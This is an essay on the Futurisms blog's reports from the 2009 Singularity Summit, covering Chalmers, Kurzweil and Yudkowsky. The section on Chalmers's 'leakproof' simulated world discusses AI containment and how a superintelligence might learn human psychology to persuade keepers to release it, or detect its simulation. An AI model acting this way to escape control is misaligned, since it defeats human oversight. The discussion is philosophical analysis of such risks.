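# Adam Keiper, Ari Schulman and the Futurisms reports from the Singularity Summit

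## The Futurisms blog and the 2009 Singularity Summit

Futurisms was a blog about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human limits, including ageing and death. Its writers opposed that view. They worked for The New Atlantis, a quarterly journal of technology and society, which hosted the blog on its website. On 3 and 4 October 2009, one of them attended the Singularity Summit in New York, a yearly public conference on machines smarter than humans, and posted reports on the talks as they happened.

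"Singularity" here means a predicted point at which machines smarter than humans change the world faster than people can foresee. In Reason's *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?*, Ronald Bailey, who covered the same conference, traced the term to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge thought that people today cannot see into a future full of self-improving machines, just as an observer outside a black hole cannot see past its edge. Singularitarians expect the Singularity and want to bring it about or steer it.

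Ari Schulman, then the journal's assistant editor, wrote the reports from the Summit. Adam Keiper, its editor, wrote for the blog too, but not these reports. Five years earlier, he had done the same kind of reporting at a nanotechnology conference where some of the same people spoke. *The Future of Human Nature* (2009), a short notice in First Things recommending the new blog, named Charles Rubin, a political scientist at Duquesne University, as a writer alongside Schulman and Keiper.

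### The journal and its objections

The journal The New Atlantis took its name from Francis Bacon's 1627 fable about a society living with advanced science. The statement of purpose in The New Atlantis (2010) presents Bacon as a champion of science who also foresaw some of the moral and political trouble it would bring. The Ethics and Public Policy Center in Washington published the journal. Keiper co-founded it in 2003, and Schulman succeeded him as editor in September 2017, according to The New Atlantis' *A Note to Our Readers* (2017).

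The New Atlantis launched the blog with *Introducing Futurisms*, which promised "civil skepticism" and named Rubin and Schulman as lead authors, with occasional contributions from other editors. According to the post, the various futurist camps all expect machines far more intelligent than people, radical changes to the human body, and a merging of minds with machines. They also expect molecular nanotechnology, the building of things molecule by molecule, to play a large part in these changes.

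The post made two objections to these beliefs. The first was that many of the technical forecasts seemed to rest more on wishes than on a rigorous assessment of what is possible. The second, which the post called the more important, was that the futurists' hopes show a mistaken understanding of the human person and of political community, one that is "shallow, solipsistic, and utopian". Someone could doubt the forecasts without thinking the goals bad, or vice versa.

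The post also gave three reasons for a journal to cover what it called a fringe: the futurists' aims have roots in the modern scientific project of Bacon and Descartes, a few of their wishes coming true could be enough to disrupt human life, and the pursuit itself does harm. First Things' *Critiquing the Project to Reengineer Humanity*, another friendly notice, took its title from the blog's tagline. Rubin later made the case in a book, *Eclipse of Man*, which The New Atlantis announced on Futurisms.

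Schulman, a writer and software developer, had already published on the technical side of the subject before the Summit. His essay "Why Minds Are Not Like Computers" appeared in the journal earlier in 2009. By his own description, its second half set out what a plan for whole brain emulation (copying a brain's structure into a computer in enough detail that the copy works as the brain does) might look like and why nobody was close to having one. Towards the end of the essay, he suggested that much of the hope for the Singularity depends on quantum computers escaping the theoretical limits of ordinary ones. Schulman returned to this in The New Atlantis (2009) during a talk on quantum computing, where he asked whether intelligence must be expressed as a computable function, that is, a rule a machine can carry out step by step. He separated this problem from limits of speed or memory, and if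 he is right to do so, faster chips alone will not solve it.

### Keiper's reports from 2004

A liveblog is a series of short posts published during an event. When The New Atlantis (2009) announced that Schulman would liveblog the Summit, it noted that the journal had also liveblogged a Foresight Institute conference five years before, when the practice was still rare. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank, held its first Conference on Advanced Nanotechnology on 22–24 October 2004 at a hotel near Washington, according to Foresight Institute's *New Conference for Advanced Nanotechnology* (2004).

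Keiper liveblogged the conference. The journalist behind the blog NanoBot, who was speaking and accepting an award there, wrote in *Foresight insight outta-sight* (2004) that Keiper was handling the blow-by-blow account "very well", which left the journalist free to gather material for later. Keiper's posts covered speeches, presentations and at least one video clip, of an interview with a cryonics client.

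One of these posts came up again in 2009. Ned Seeman, a chemist at New York University, spoke at both conferences under the title "DNA: Not Merely the Secret of Life". Schulman soon lost interest in the 2009 talk. In a lunchtime post for The New Atlantis, he called it a sidetrack from the Singularity and referred readers to either Seeman's abstract or Keiper's 2004 commentary, presuming the content had not changed. He did not mention what Keiper had thought of the talk.

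The subject was DNA as a building material. In *DNA*, an abstract for a third talk of the same title, Seeman (2005) described joining double helices so that they branch, then linking the branched pieces by their "sticky" ends, short loose strands that bind to a matching strand. His group had worked on this since the early 1980s and had built polyhedra out of DNA. A listener at the 2004 conference, writing on the Bayesian Investor Blog (2004), thought the important news in Seeman's talk might be a device resembling a ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, but was not sure. Schulman's word "sidetrack" seems a little hasty, because the blog's launch post had included molecular nanotechnology among the core futurist beliefs.

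### The Summit in New York

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), organized the conference. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute, whose stated concern was how to make very intelligent machines friendly to human beings. The Summits began in 2006, and this was the fourth and, as Reason noted, the first on the East Coast. The organizers' press release, Singularity Summit (2009), gave the venue as Kaufmann Hall at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre in Manhattan.

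A weekend ticket cost $498, according to *Machine Intelligence*, an article for Forbes (Myers 2009). In *The Singularity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson relayed an offer of half-price registration to readers of his blog. Myers and David Orban of the website Singularity Hub both put attendance at more than 800, while Bailey put it at about 900. Myers also reported that the investor Peter Thiel, one of the speakers, had given the institute more than $100,000.

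The audience heard more than 30 speeches and panels over two days. Andy Ross's *Singularity Summit 2009*, a page that also collects press reports, lists talks first on brain emulation, then on routes to artificial intelligence, quantum computing, consciousness and the mathematics of intelligent agents. Sunday's talks ranged more widely, covering technological forecasting, the organization of science, longevity, robotic cars, economics and global risks. Each speaker had little time. The timetable that Kittross (2009) posted before the event gave the psychologist Gary Marcus 25 minutes on Sunday afternoon before Thiel was due to begin, and gave Yudkowsky half an hour.

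McCabe (2010) announced in *Singularity Summit 2010 in San Francisco to Explore Intelligence Augmentation* that the next Summit would move to a 1,100-seat hotel ballroom in San Francisco and run on 14–15 August 2010. In 2012 Singularity University, co-founded by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, bought the Summit's name from MIRI. Davis (2025) remarked in a letter to a journalist that nobody had heard of the Summit since.

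All the known Futurisms reports from a Singularity Summit date from 2009. In June 2010 Schulman covered the H+ Summit at Harvard, a transhumanist conference with several of the same people. In The New Atlantis (2010) he compared the two events, noting that the H+ Summit had many women speakers while the Singularity Summit had had one.

### How Schulman covered it

In most posts, Schulman named the speaker and the talk, linked to the abstract, and paraphrased in the present tense as the talk went on, adding his own comments, often in brackets. His post on Michael Nielsen's quantum computing talk clearly records Nielsen's warning against the popular picture of a quantum computer as a machine in many states at once. If that were the whole story, Nielsen argued, an ordinary computer could simulate it efficiently, but quantum computers are supposed to do what ordinary ones cannot. Nielsen then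 offered the complete mathematics of the subject in under ten minutes, and Schulman filmed it instead of summarizing. The video did not turn out well, so the central part of the talk is missing from the post.

Schulman resumed his account at Nielsen's closing speculation that ordinary artificial intelligences might one day build quantum ones, setting off a further Singularity that the ordinary ones could not understand. He added, "That sounds pleasant".

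His account of Sunday's panel on scientific method is sharper. The moderator, James Jorasch, suggested retraining scientists to work on artificial intelligence, and the audience applauded. Jorasch also wondered whether the iPhone app that tracked his sleep was making him more of a robot, and the economist Robin Hanson replied that this is called civilization. Schulman commented in The New Atlantis, "I guess Rome fell for lack of apps." Because the posts mix reporting with ridicule, they are good evidence of how a critic heard the talks, but it is safer to check the details of a speaker's argument against another account where one exists.

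There are also gaps, most of which Schulman owned up to:

- He watched the opening talks by Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute and Anders Sandberg of Oxford University but did not blog them, because he was having trouble with his setup.
- He gave Seeman's talk two sentences and the pointer to Keiper.
- He left out the philosopher Gary Drescher's lecture on game theory and optimal choices. As he explained in The New Atlantis, it was too dense to condense and not especially relevant.
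- He skipped the first few short talks on Sunday, which he thought peripheral, to "spare my sanity".

Two of these omissions matter for judging the coverage. Sandberg spoke about a technical roadmap for whole brain emulation, which Schulman's essay had said was lacking. Schulman dismissed the talk as a hodgepodge but admitted he had been distracted. Bailey came away from the same talk with definite claims: an emulated human brain was only 20 years off, though nobody knew whether a one-to-one copy would produce a mind. Schulman later directed readers to Popular Science reporter Stuart Fox's account of the two opening talks.

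The Sunday omission is odder because Schulman had written on Saturday night that he was looking forward to talks on the exponential growth of technology, which had so far come up only in Kurzweil's remarks. Ross lists Bela Nagy of the Santa Fe Institute, who compared forecasts of technological progress, just before the speakers on the Sunday panel. Schulman therefore very probably missed the talk that most directly tested claims of exponential growth.

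### Reviews and rankings

After the last talk on Saturday, Schulman reviewed the day in The New Atlantis. He found most of the talks dry, too short to give more than an overview, yet too detailed for listeners to absorb. He suspected that many speakers had adapted lectures from elsewhere and added a few words about the Singularity at the start and end. Some evidence supports this. Seeman had been using the title of his talk since at least 2004, and an attendee who blogged for Discover recognized Stuart Hameroff's talk on consciousness as basically the one Hameroff had given at another conference.

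The New Atlantis followed on Monday with a post of photographs, *Scenes from the Singularity Summit* (2009). In it, Schulman invited readers to judge the demographics of the crowd and pointed out that Salamon, who spoke both first and last, was the only woman presenter. In his closing review, published within days of the conference, he praised the smooth organization but argued that the academic format did not suit what was really a movement. Al Fin (2009) quoted the review at length in *Singularity Summit Postscript* and called Schulman's point of view a useful counterpoint to "gee whiz futurism".

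On 10 November, with most of the videos online, Schulman listed in The New Atlantis the ones he thought best. His two sets of verdicts are close to each other:

| Speaker and subject | Review of 3 October | List of 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| David Chalmers, philosopher, on simulation and the Singularity | "far and away the best talk of the day" | Among the best, listed first |
| Peter Thiel on economics and the Singularity | Had not yet spoken | Among the best |
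| Stephen Wolfram, software developer, in conversation with the novelist Gregory Benford | Fascinating | Among the best |
| Brad Templeton on robotic cars | Had not yet spoken | Also worthwhile: entertaining, ambitious, plausible |
| Juergen Schmidhuber, computer scientist, on creativity | Thought-provoking but "mostly bunk" | Also worthwhile: lively, "if silly" |
| Michael Nielsen on quantum computing | The right mix of technical and broad | Also worthwhile, for one segment |

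Other attendees agreed with some of these assessments. The Discover blogger counted Nielsen's among the best short technical talks they had seen, and Myers called Templeton's a crowd favourite.

Kurzweil, the most celebrated speaker, is on neither list. His absence from the later one may not mean much, since a few videos were still missing in November, but Schulman's other posts leave little doubt that he disliked Kurzweil's talks. He wrote in The New Atlantis that Kurzweil rambled on Saturday and was the only speaker to run over time, by twenty minutes. The closing review was at least as critical of Kurzweil's Sunday talk.

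Schulman ranked Thiel near the top even though Thiel made the case for the Singularity and Schulman had doubts about it. He preferred Chalmers to everyone else on Saturday because Chalmers directly addressed what would decide whether the Singularity happens at all, although Schulman found Chalmers's remarks on ethics "rather suspect".

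## Kurzweil and Chalmers on whether superhuman machines will come

David Chalmers, then at the Australian National University, gave a talk called "Simulation and the Singularity". In a post of the same name for The New Atlantis, Schulman introduced him as "a rock-star philosopher, like Ian Malcolm", the mathematician in *Jurassic Park* who warns that the dinosaurs will get out. The comparison suits the talk, since Chalmers spent much of it on how to keep intelligent programs confined. Kurzweil spoke last that day and used part of his time to answer Chalmers.

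Chalmers later turned the talk into a paper, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). The talk and the paper both start from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a machine better than any that people could build, and that machine could build a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and Chalmers uses "Singularity" for this process alone. Kurzweil's case rests on the broader claim that technology in general is progressing at an accelerating rate, so a person could accept either claim and reject the other.

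### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers defined three levels. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. In the paper, the argument runs as follows:

1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
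3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore, before too long, there will be AI++.

"Before long" here means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every step also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

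Chalmers supported the first step with whole brain emulation. He argued that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey laws, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be AI because it would behave roughly as a human does. Some philosophers deny that any computer could do this. Roger Penrose, for example, thinks the brain depends on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replied that engineers could then build devices that use the same processes, because his argument doesn't require AI to be an ordinary computer. Schulman had raised the question of whether intelligence must be a computable function during the quantum computing talk. If Chalmers is right, superhuman machines could still come even if the answer is no, although not from the computers that Kurzweil had in mind.

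Chalmers distinguished intelligence from speed, since a faster machine is not necessarily more intelligent, but he also described how the two might grow together. If human-level machines take two years to double the speed of computers, then once they run on the faster computers they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. Speed would grow without limit within 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Yudkowsky had published this example in 1996. Chalmers accepted that physical limits would keep speed from becoming infinite, but he thought human brains were probably nowhere near those limits.

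That is a partial answer to Andy Kittross, who wrote in *David Chalmers* (2009) that he found the argument plausible except for the assumption that anyone could build AI+, since human-level intelligence might be the highest possible. The point about physical limits is a reason to doubt this, though it applies more clearly to speed than to intelligence.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci was much harsher. He heard Chalmers give a version of the talk at the City University of New York that autumn and attacked it on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009). He complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, that he extrapolated from the growth of computing power, which Chalmers denied, and that he used "absent defeaters" to make the argument impossible to lose. The paper contradicts most of this. It defines the three terms, and Chalmers had already given versions of those definitions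 at the Summit. He also wrote that hardware trends are a poor guide, because the bottleneck is software and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He pointed out that counting anything that prevents a Singularity as a defeater would make the conclusion nearly trivial, so he defined the term more narrowly.

Pigliucci made a stronger objection when he asked what "intelligence" means. There is no agreed way to measure it, so it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to have far more of it than a person. Chalmers began by assuming that such a measure exists.

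Schulman, a sceptic who had argued in an essay that minds are not like computers, ranked this talk above the others, probably because its numbered premises let him look for his own objection among the steps. Chalmers thought that such premises show opponents exactly which claim they have to deny and what follows if they do. Razib Khan, the Discover blogger, wrote in *Singularity Summit 2009* that Chalmers admitted to being an outsider and played around with the assumptions of the Singularitarians.

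### Evolving minds in a sealed world

The attendee David Wood was as impressed as Schulman. In his account, Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, named Chalmers the star speaker of the day and listed the four ways of increasing machine intelligence that Chalmers had considered:

- direct programming, which he called "really hard"
- brain emulation, which was "not extendible", presumably because a copy of a brain comes with no recipe for a better one
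- learning, which was "still hard"
- simulated evolution, "where my money is"

In simulated evolution, people would fill a virtual world with programs, select the cleverest, and let these produce the next generation. Stuart Fox of Popular Science reported in *Singularity Summit 2009* that Chalmers pointed to human intelligence as proof that the method can work. In Kittross's view, the method also avoids the objection that designing a mind is beyond human ability, because it does not need a designer who understands intelligence.

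Chalmers also thought this was the safest route, provided that the virtual world was "leakproof". People would go slowly and watch what happened inside, but the inhabitants would receive no information from outside, not even about how people reacted to them. Otherwise a superhuman intelligence might learn enough about its keepers to talk them into letting it out. According to Fox's report, the keepers would also adjust the world so that programs with traits friendly to humans did well and hostile traits died out.

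Once AI++ existed, people would have to choose between switching it off, accepting a lower place beside it, and joining it. Chalmers preferred to join it. A person would enter the simulated world by having their neurons replaced with digital parts, one at a time and while awake, so that they remained the same person. Chalmers expected to die too early for this, but a superintelligence might be able to reconstruct him and others like him from records.

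Schulman gives no reason in his review for The New Atlantis for being suspicious of Chalmers's ethics, but the most likely reason is the selection scheme. Chalmers's argument depends on programs as intelligent as people, and under his safety plan people would breed these programs, deceive them about where they live and eliminate those with the wrong character. Fox also noticed the difficulty, remarking that pulling the plug "may or may not be genocide". Pigliucci saw no difficulty and thought unplugging the machines was the obvious solution.

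Wood quoted Schulman's praise of the talk but left out the sentence about ethics. Some of his readers were more critical. Martin Budden, who had read about the talk, agreed that evolution was the path to AI but found the leakproof world "repugnant, arrogant and ill-advised". He objected to caging any intelligence, however comfortable the cage. He also doubted that people could build a cage to hold something cleverer than themselves, comparing them to the inventor of a cipher who cannot break it and so believes it secure. He thought even a cage that worked could backfire, because minds that grew up inside it would regard people as jailers. Minds that grew up among people might instead see them as "rather dimwitted parents" and feel some affection for them.

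Another reader, Darren Reynolds, pointed out that a leakproof world would let no information out either, so there would be no point in running it. A commenter called gwern thought that a world complex enough to grow an AI would need constant maintenance from outside, and noted that ordinary programs have often detected that they are running on a simulated computer.

Wood conceded that Budden was probably right about leaks, but thought the question deserved more research. On the ethics, he said that nobody minds closing a spreadsheet, but people will feel increasingly uneasy about closing more intelligent programs, whatever method is used to make them. He argued that this was a reason to be more thoughtful, but not to stop. This answers Budden's general complaint about caging, but it is a weaker defense of the plan to weed out unfriendly minds, which is specific to Chalmers's method.

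Chalmers seems to have accepted the practical objections. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"*, an online summary of the paper, includes the problem Reynolds described. If people are to get any use from the AI, some information has to leave its sealed world, and an AI that can communicate could work out human psychology and persuade someone to release it. Kittross had called the sealed world the most concrete safety proposal he had heard, but within a year Chalmers no longer believed it would hold a superintelligence that wanted to leave.

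### Kurzweil on copying the brain

The organizers had advertised Kurzweil's Saturday talk as a lecture on exponential growth, according to KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009). On stage, he said he would respond to the other speakers instead. Schulman reported in The New Atlantis (2009) that Kurzweil disagreed with Chalmers mainly about how to pursue the Singularity, and treated some of Chalmers's questions as not really important.

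In his main reply, Kurzweil said that engineering a brain emulation will teach people how intelligence works, and that they can then improve on it. Nobody claims, he said, that emulating a brain will simply give them AI. Schulman objected that Kurzweil and his followers often say this without explaining how it will happen. He asked why copying something at a very low level should reveal its higher-level structure.

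Anders Sandberg's talk that morning, which Schulman had dismissed, dealt with this. Jata (2009), in *Singularity Summit*, invited attendees to share their notes, and Bryan Bishop posted a rough transcript. In it, Sandberg describes how a team could emulate a brain without first having to know what memory or consciousness is. They would slice the brain, scan the slices, and simulate the cells and their connections. The scans would need a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Some machines could already scan more finely than that, but only for tiny volumes of tissue.

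Sandberg was optimistic that the brain would turn out to be like a gas, whose pressure can be calculated without following each molecule. Emulators could then ignore the finest details. He wanted to find out by experiment whether an emulated brain would have a mind.

Sandberg's account supports Schulman's question, because people who can copy a brain without understanding it would not automatically understand it once the copy was built. Kurzweil could still answer that the copy ought to help them understand it, since researchers could presumably stop, alter and rerun an emulated brain in ways that they cannot with a living one. Jata's notes on the next speaker, Randal Koene, mention a "virtual brain lab" in which scientists could test their models. Kurzweil, at least in Schulman's account, did not say whether this would help enough to design a better brain.

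Schulman also objected to Kurzweil's position on quantum effects. Kurzweil denied that they play a part in brain processes, but left open whether consciousness might need them. Schulman could not see how something could be involved in consciousness without being involved in the brain. Like Chalmers, Kurzweil defended replacing the brain with mechanical parts. He argued that the brain is already changing and replacing itself all the time.

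Other speakers wanted to find the principles of intelligence instead of copying a brain. Marcus Hutter looked for first principles from which to build artificial intelligence. Juergen Schmidhuber proposed that curiosity, art, science and humour all come from compression progress, the satisfaction of finding a shorter description of what one has observed. Schulman titled his New Atlantis post on Schmidhuber "Asking too much of 'compression'", so he was wary of stretching one idea from computer science to cover most of mental life, as well as doubtful about emulation.

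### Kurzweil's answer to his critics

Schulman had hoped that Kurzweil's Sunday talk, "Critics of the Singularity", would be better organized. Kurzweil opened by claiming that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would save the world if everything else was going to hell. He then turned to people who insist that computers will never do some particular thing, and listed abilities that earlier critics had ruled out but computers had since acquired. He called the critics' reasoning an "argument from incredulity". They could not imagine how a machine would do something, so they concluded that no machine would. Schulman agreed in The New Atlantis (2009), calling the point important and the critics' argument weak.

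Schulman also accepted Kurzweil's explanation of why people keep making this mistake. Once engineers understand how to do something, such as sequencing a genome or building a car that drives itself, it loses its mystery and people stop being impressed. But Schulman saw a drawback that Kurzweil had missed. If understanding removes wonder, then scientific progress leaves people with less of it, and the Singularity itself might seem mundane once it arrived. "And where will we go from there?" he asked. This objection concerns the hopes people place in the Singularity and gives no reason to doubt that the machines will come.

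Kurzweil went on to relinquishment, the proposal that people should give up certain dangerous technologies altogether. The computer scientist Bill Joy had made the best-known case for it nearly ten years earlier, in an essay he wrote after meeting Kurzweil. Kurzweil gave three reasons against it:

- People would lose the great benefits of the technologies.
- Only a totalitarian government could enforce the ban.
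- The work would continue underground.

Kurzweil added that the last two were the message of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Schulman suggested that he reread the book. Kurzweil was not entirely wrong, since Huxley's rulers do suppress some science, but they keep control with technology, growing babies in bottles and handing out a drug that makes people content. A reader could equally take the novel as a warning against the kind of technology Joy wanted to give up.

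It is a pity that Schulman did not answer the three reasons, because relinquishment matters to the forecast as well as to the ethics. A successful ban would be one of Chalmers's defeaters. Chalmers thought that nothing internal to AI could rule out such a ban, whereas Kurzweil needed to show that it was unworkable or too harmful. Kurzweil's second and third reasons pose a reasonable dilemma, since a weak ban would fail and a strong one would require tyranny, but he would also have had to consider bans of intermediate strength.

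The most serious charge in Schulman's post was that Kurzweil was "picking really low-hanging fruit" by correcting common misconceptions, which any clever person can do, instead of engaging with the best critics. Schulman didn't name these critics, but they may include those Chalmers responds to in his paper: Penrose; Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that human thought consists of following rules; and John Searle, who argued that a program could behave like a mind without understanding anything. Kurzweil had mentioned Searle on Saturday, but by Schulman's account only to call him a dummy.

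### The forecasts in late 2026

Chalmers's paper lists several predicted dates. At the Summit, Itamar Arel of the University of Tennessee asked the audience who expected artificial general intelligence within ten years. Schulman reported in The New Atlantis that about a fifth raised their hands and that Arel was surprised so few did.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
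| Good, 1965 | A machine far beyond human intellect by 2000 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity by 2021 | Missed; he had withdrawn it long before |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2030 | Open, and far more plausible than in 2009 |
| Arel, 2009 | General AI possible within ten years | Missed |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Would be surprised by human-level AI before about 2040 | Looks too cautious |

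The best AI systems now do better than most people at mathematics and programming, and they help build their successors, which is a beginning of the process Good described. This progress supports Kurzweil's reply to the argument from incredulity and weakens Pigliucci's remark that AI had little to show for decades of work.

Chalmers seems to have been wrong about the route. Engineers train today's systems on enormous amounts of human writing and then by trial and error, which is closest to the "learning" he rated "still hard". His main safety rule was to keep information about people away from the machines, but developers start by giving them as much of it as they can find.

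None of this settles the dispute over emulation, because nobody made these systems by copying a brain. But engineers can read every number inside a trained neural network, a more complete view than any scanner gives of a brain, and they still understand only part of how it reaches its answers. By analogy, that gives some support to Schulman's doubt that making a low-level copy of a brain would be enough to understand it.

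## Yudkowsky, Salamon and Thiel on risk and rational choice

On Sunday afternoon the Summit's speakers moved from discussing whether superhuman machines will come to discussing how people should act when the stakes are enormous. Yudkowsky and Salamon, both of the Singularity Institute, argued that people reason badly about existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Thiel thought the audience should worry more about progress being too slow.

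### Yudkowsky on why people neglect extinction

Yudkowsky called his talk "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks". A cognitive bias is an error of judgement that people make repeatedly and in the same direction. According to Schulman's post in The New Atlantis (2009), Yudkowsky described many such errors before turning to risk. He said people misjudge even familiar dangers, and greatly overestimate how many deaths homicide causes compared with stomach cancer. He thought they judge the risk of extinction even less accurately, and attributed this to five biases.

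Schulman gave each of the five only a few words, but Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, had already described experiments on most of them. Four of the five work as follows:

- **Scope insensitivity.** The size of a disaster has little effect on how much people care about it. Researchers asked three groups how large a tax increase they would accept to stop birds drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Someone who feels the same way about human deaths will not find extinction much worse than an ordinary catastrophe.
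- **Availability.** People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Newspapers report murders more than cancers, and nobody remembers an extinction.
- **Imaginability.** People find it hard to picture future technologies, so they also find it hard to picture the harm these might do.
- **Conformity.** People look to each other to see whether there is an emergency. In one experiment, 75% of subjects who were alone when smoke came under the door went to report it. Only 10% did so when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

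The fifth was the conjunction fallacy, which Schulman singled out for criticism. Yudkowsky ended by asking why Americans spend millions on football and so little on existential threats, and answered that people are crazy.

Schulman found him more condescending than any other speaker. In *Singularity Summit 2009*, Khan summarized the talk as "Most people are stupid" and recommended the standard book on biases.

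### The conjunction fallacy

The fallacy breaks a rule that Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called perhaps the most basic in probability. For any two statements A and B, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Every case in which both are true is also a case in which A is true, so A and B together can't be more likely than A alone.

In their best-known experiment, the two psychologists described a woman named Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination and social justice. 88 undergraduates then ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable, and 89% of them ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

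Schulman called this kind of example "ridiculous". He wrote that plausible does not mean probable, and that people are more willing to believe something happened when they hear a reason for it. He thought this was rational, since effects have causes. He added that Wikipedia's explanation of the fallacy made much more sense than Yudkowsky's.

The objection has some force against the Linda experiment. A student might take "probable" to mean "fitting the description", and a feminist bank teller does fit better. In *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, Collins quotes Yudkowsky's reply that researchers asked a separate group how much each statement resembled Linda, and the answers correlated at 0.99 with the probability rankings. Yudkowsky took this to show that people use resemblance to judge probability, but the result would be much the same if the students had misunderstood "probable". Psychologists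 have also found that the error becomes much rarer when they ask for numbers of people instead of probabilities, which suggests that wording accounts for part of it.

It is much harder to apply the objection to an experiment with dice. The die had four green faces and two red ones, and the experimenters would roll it 20 times. Each student chose one of three sequences and would win $25 if it came up on successive rolls:

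1. RGRRR
2. GRGRRR
3. GRRRRR

Of 125 students, 65% chose the second sequence. But the second sequence is the first with an extra G in front, so whenever the second comes up, the first does too. From any given starting roll, the chance of the first sequence is (1/3)⁴ × (2/3), or 2 in 243. The extra green multiplies this by 2/3. The students had money at stake, did not have to interpret the word "probable", and were given no story about causes. Most likely, they chose the sequence with the most green because the die was mostly green.

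In a third experiment, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a break in relations, and gave significantly higher figures. Schulman's point about causes fits this case well, because the invasion is a reason for the break. Yudkowsky noted in his blog post *Conjunction Fallacy* that each group saw only one statement, so the first could not have read its question as "a break but no invasion". The forecasters who heard about Poland may have responded sensibly to a possibility that the others had overlooked. But the two sets of estimates cannot both be right, and an analyst who had overlooked the most likely cause of a crisis would have been badly prepared for it.

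Yudkowsky himself draws Schulman's distinction between plausible and probable. He wrote that an extra detail can make a story more plausible while making it less probable, and complained that people then act on the plausibility. He suspected that they would pay more to prevent a nanotechnological war started by China than to defend against a nanotechnological attack from anyone, though the second would protect them against more threats.

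The opposite error, underestimating the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen, matters more for extinction. If there are seven independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of escaping all seven is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so at least one is more likely than not to occur. Humanity could end in any of several ways, and someone who considers them one at a time and finds each improbable may be too confident that humanity will survive.

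Schulman could have used the conjunction fallacy to criticise futurists and their predictions. Yudkowsky ends his blog post by asking readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. Futurisms had complained in its launch post that futurists' forecasts rest on wishes, and the conjunction rule gives a precise reason to distrust the more elaborate ones.

### Schulman's three objections

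At the end of his post, Schulman granted that societies plan for large dangers less rationally than they could. He then raised three problems "off the top of my head".

The first was that people do not agree on what the existential threats are. He wrote that this must be settled through politics and persuasion, and that scientists and technocrats cannot settle it for everyone else because the question involves values "beyond the reach of mere rationality".

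There was evidence for this at the Summit. Yudkowsky feared extinction, Thiel feared stagnation, and on a panel that afternoon the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey counted ageing as an existential risk. What people count as a loss also depends partly on their values. Someone who thinks intelligent machines would be worthy successors to humanity will judge a future without people differently from someone who doesn't.

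But part of the question is factual, because the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth this century does not depend on anyone's values. If voters misjudge such chances because they cannot remember an example, their political decisions will contain the same error. Schulman gave a good reason for not leaving the decision to experts, but it does not justify the amount people spend now.

Schulman's second objection was that Yudkowsky's picture of people as irrational and stupid was far too simple. This seems fair to the talk as Schulman reported it, but less fair to Yudkowsky's written work. In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky said that the mental shortcuts behind these biases often give good approximate answers quickly. He also wrote that bystanders who do nothing are usually unsure whether there is an emergency, and are not simply selfish. He warned readers against using the research as a weapon,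 since people who look for biases only in their opponents become slower to change their own minds. Schulman's account of the talk includes no such warning.

But the errors are large, and experts make them too. Researchers asked seven internationally known engineers to predict the height at which an embankment would make its foundation fail. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it.

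Schulman's third objection defended football. "If we spent all our money on forestalling existential threats," he wrote, people would lose sight of life and what they live for. This does not answer Yudkowsky, who by Schulman's own account asked why the country spends so little on these threats and could have been satisfied with a small share of the football money.

A better version of the objection imagines a person who ranks every use of money by how many lives it can be expected to save. Preventing extinction would beat football for the first dollar and probably for the millionth, and it isn't clear when any money would go to football. Yudkowsky could reply that the cheapest and most useful precautions come first, so each further dollar does less good. That would limit spending on precautions in practice, but football would still have to be justified by the lives it saves, which is what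 Schulman seems to have disliked.

### The readers' replies

A reader commenting on the post objected to the phrase "mere rationality", taking it as a sign that the blogger valued reason less than the average scientist does. The reader wouldn't call the average person crazy, but agreed with Yudkowsky that what now counts as sane "is set by a very low bar". A long-time reader of Yudkowsky's blog, they attributed the missing details to the 20-minute slot. They had heard before that Yudkowsky was condescending, and now believed it a little more.

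The blogger, presumably Schulman, answered that he was a scientist by training and valued scientific reason, but that he also valued another kind of reason, which includes judgements about what is good. He thought most scientists call this kind irrational while using a poorer form of it in everyday speech. He also claimed that philosophers had shown decades ago that the "hyper-rational project" of Yudkowsky and Salamon was impossible. This claim is much bolder than anything in the post, and he neither named the philosophers nor said what they had proved. Even a successful argument against basing all of ethics on calculation would not show that people cannot get better at estimating risks.

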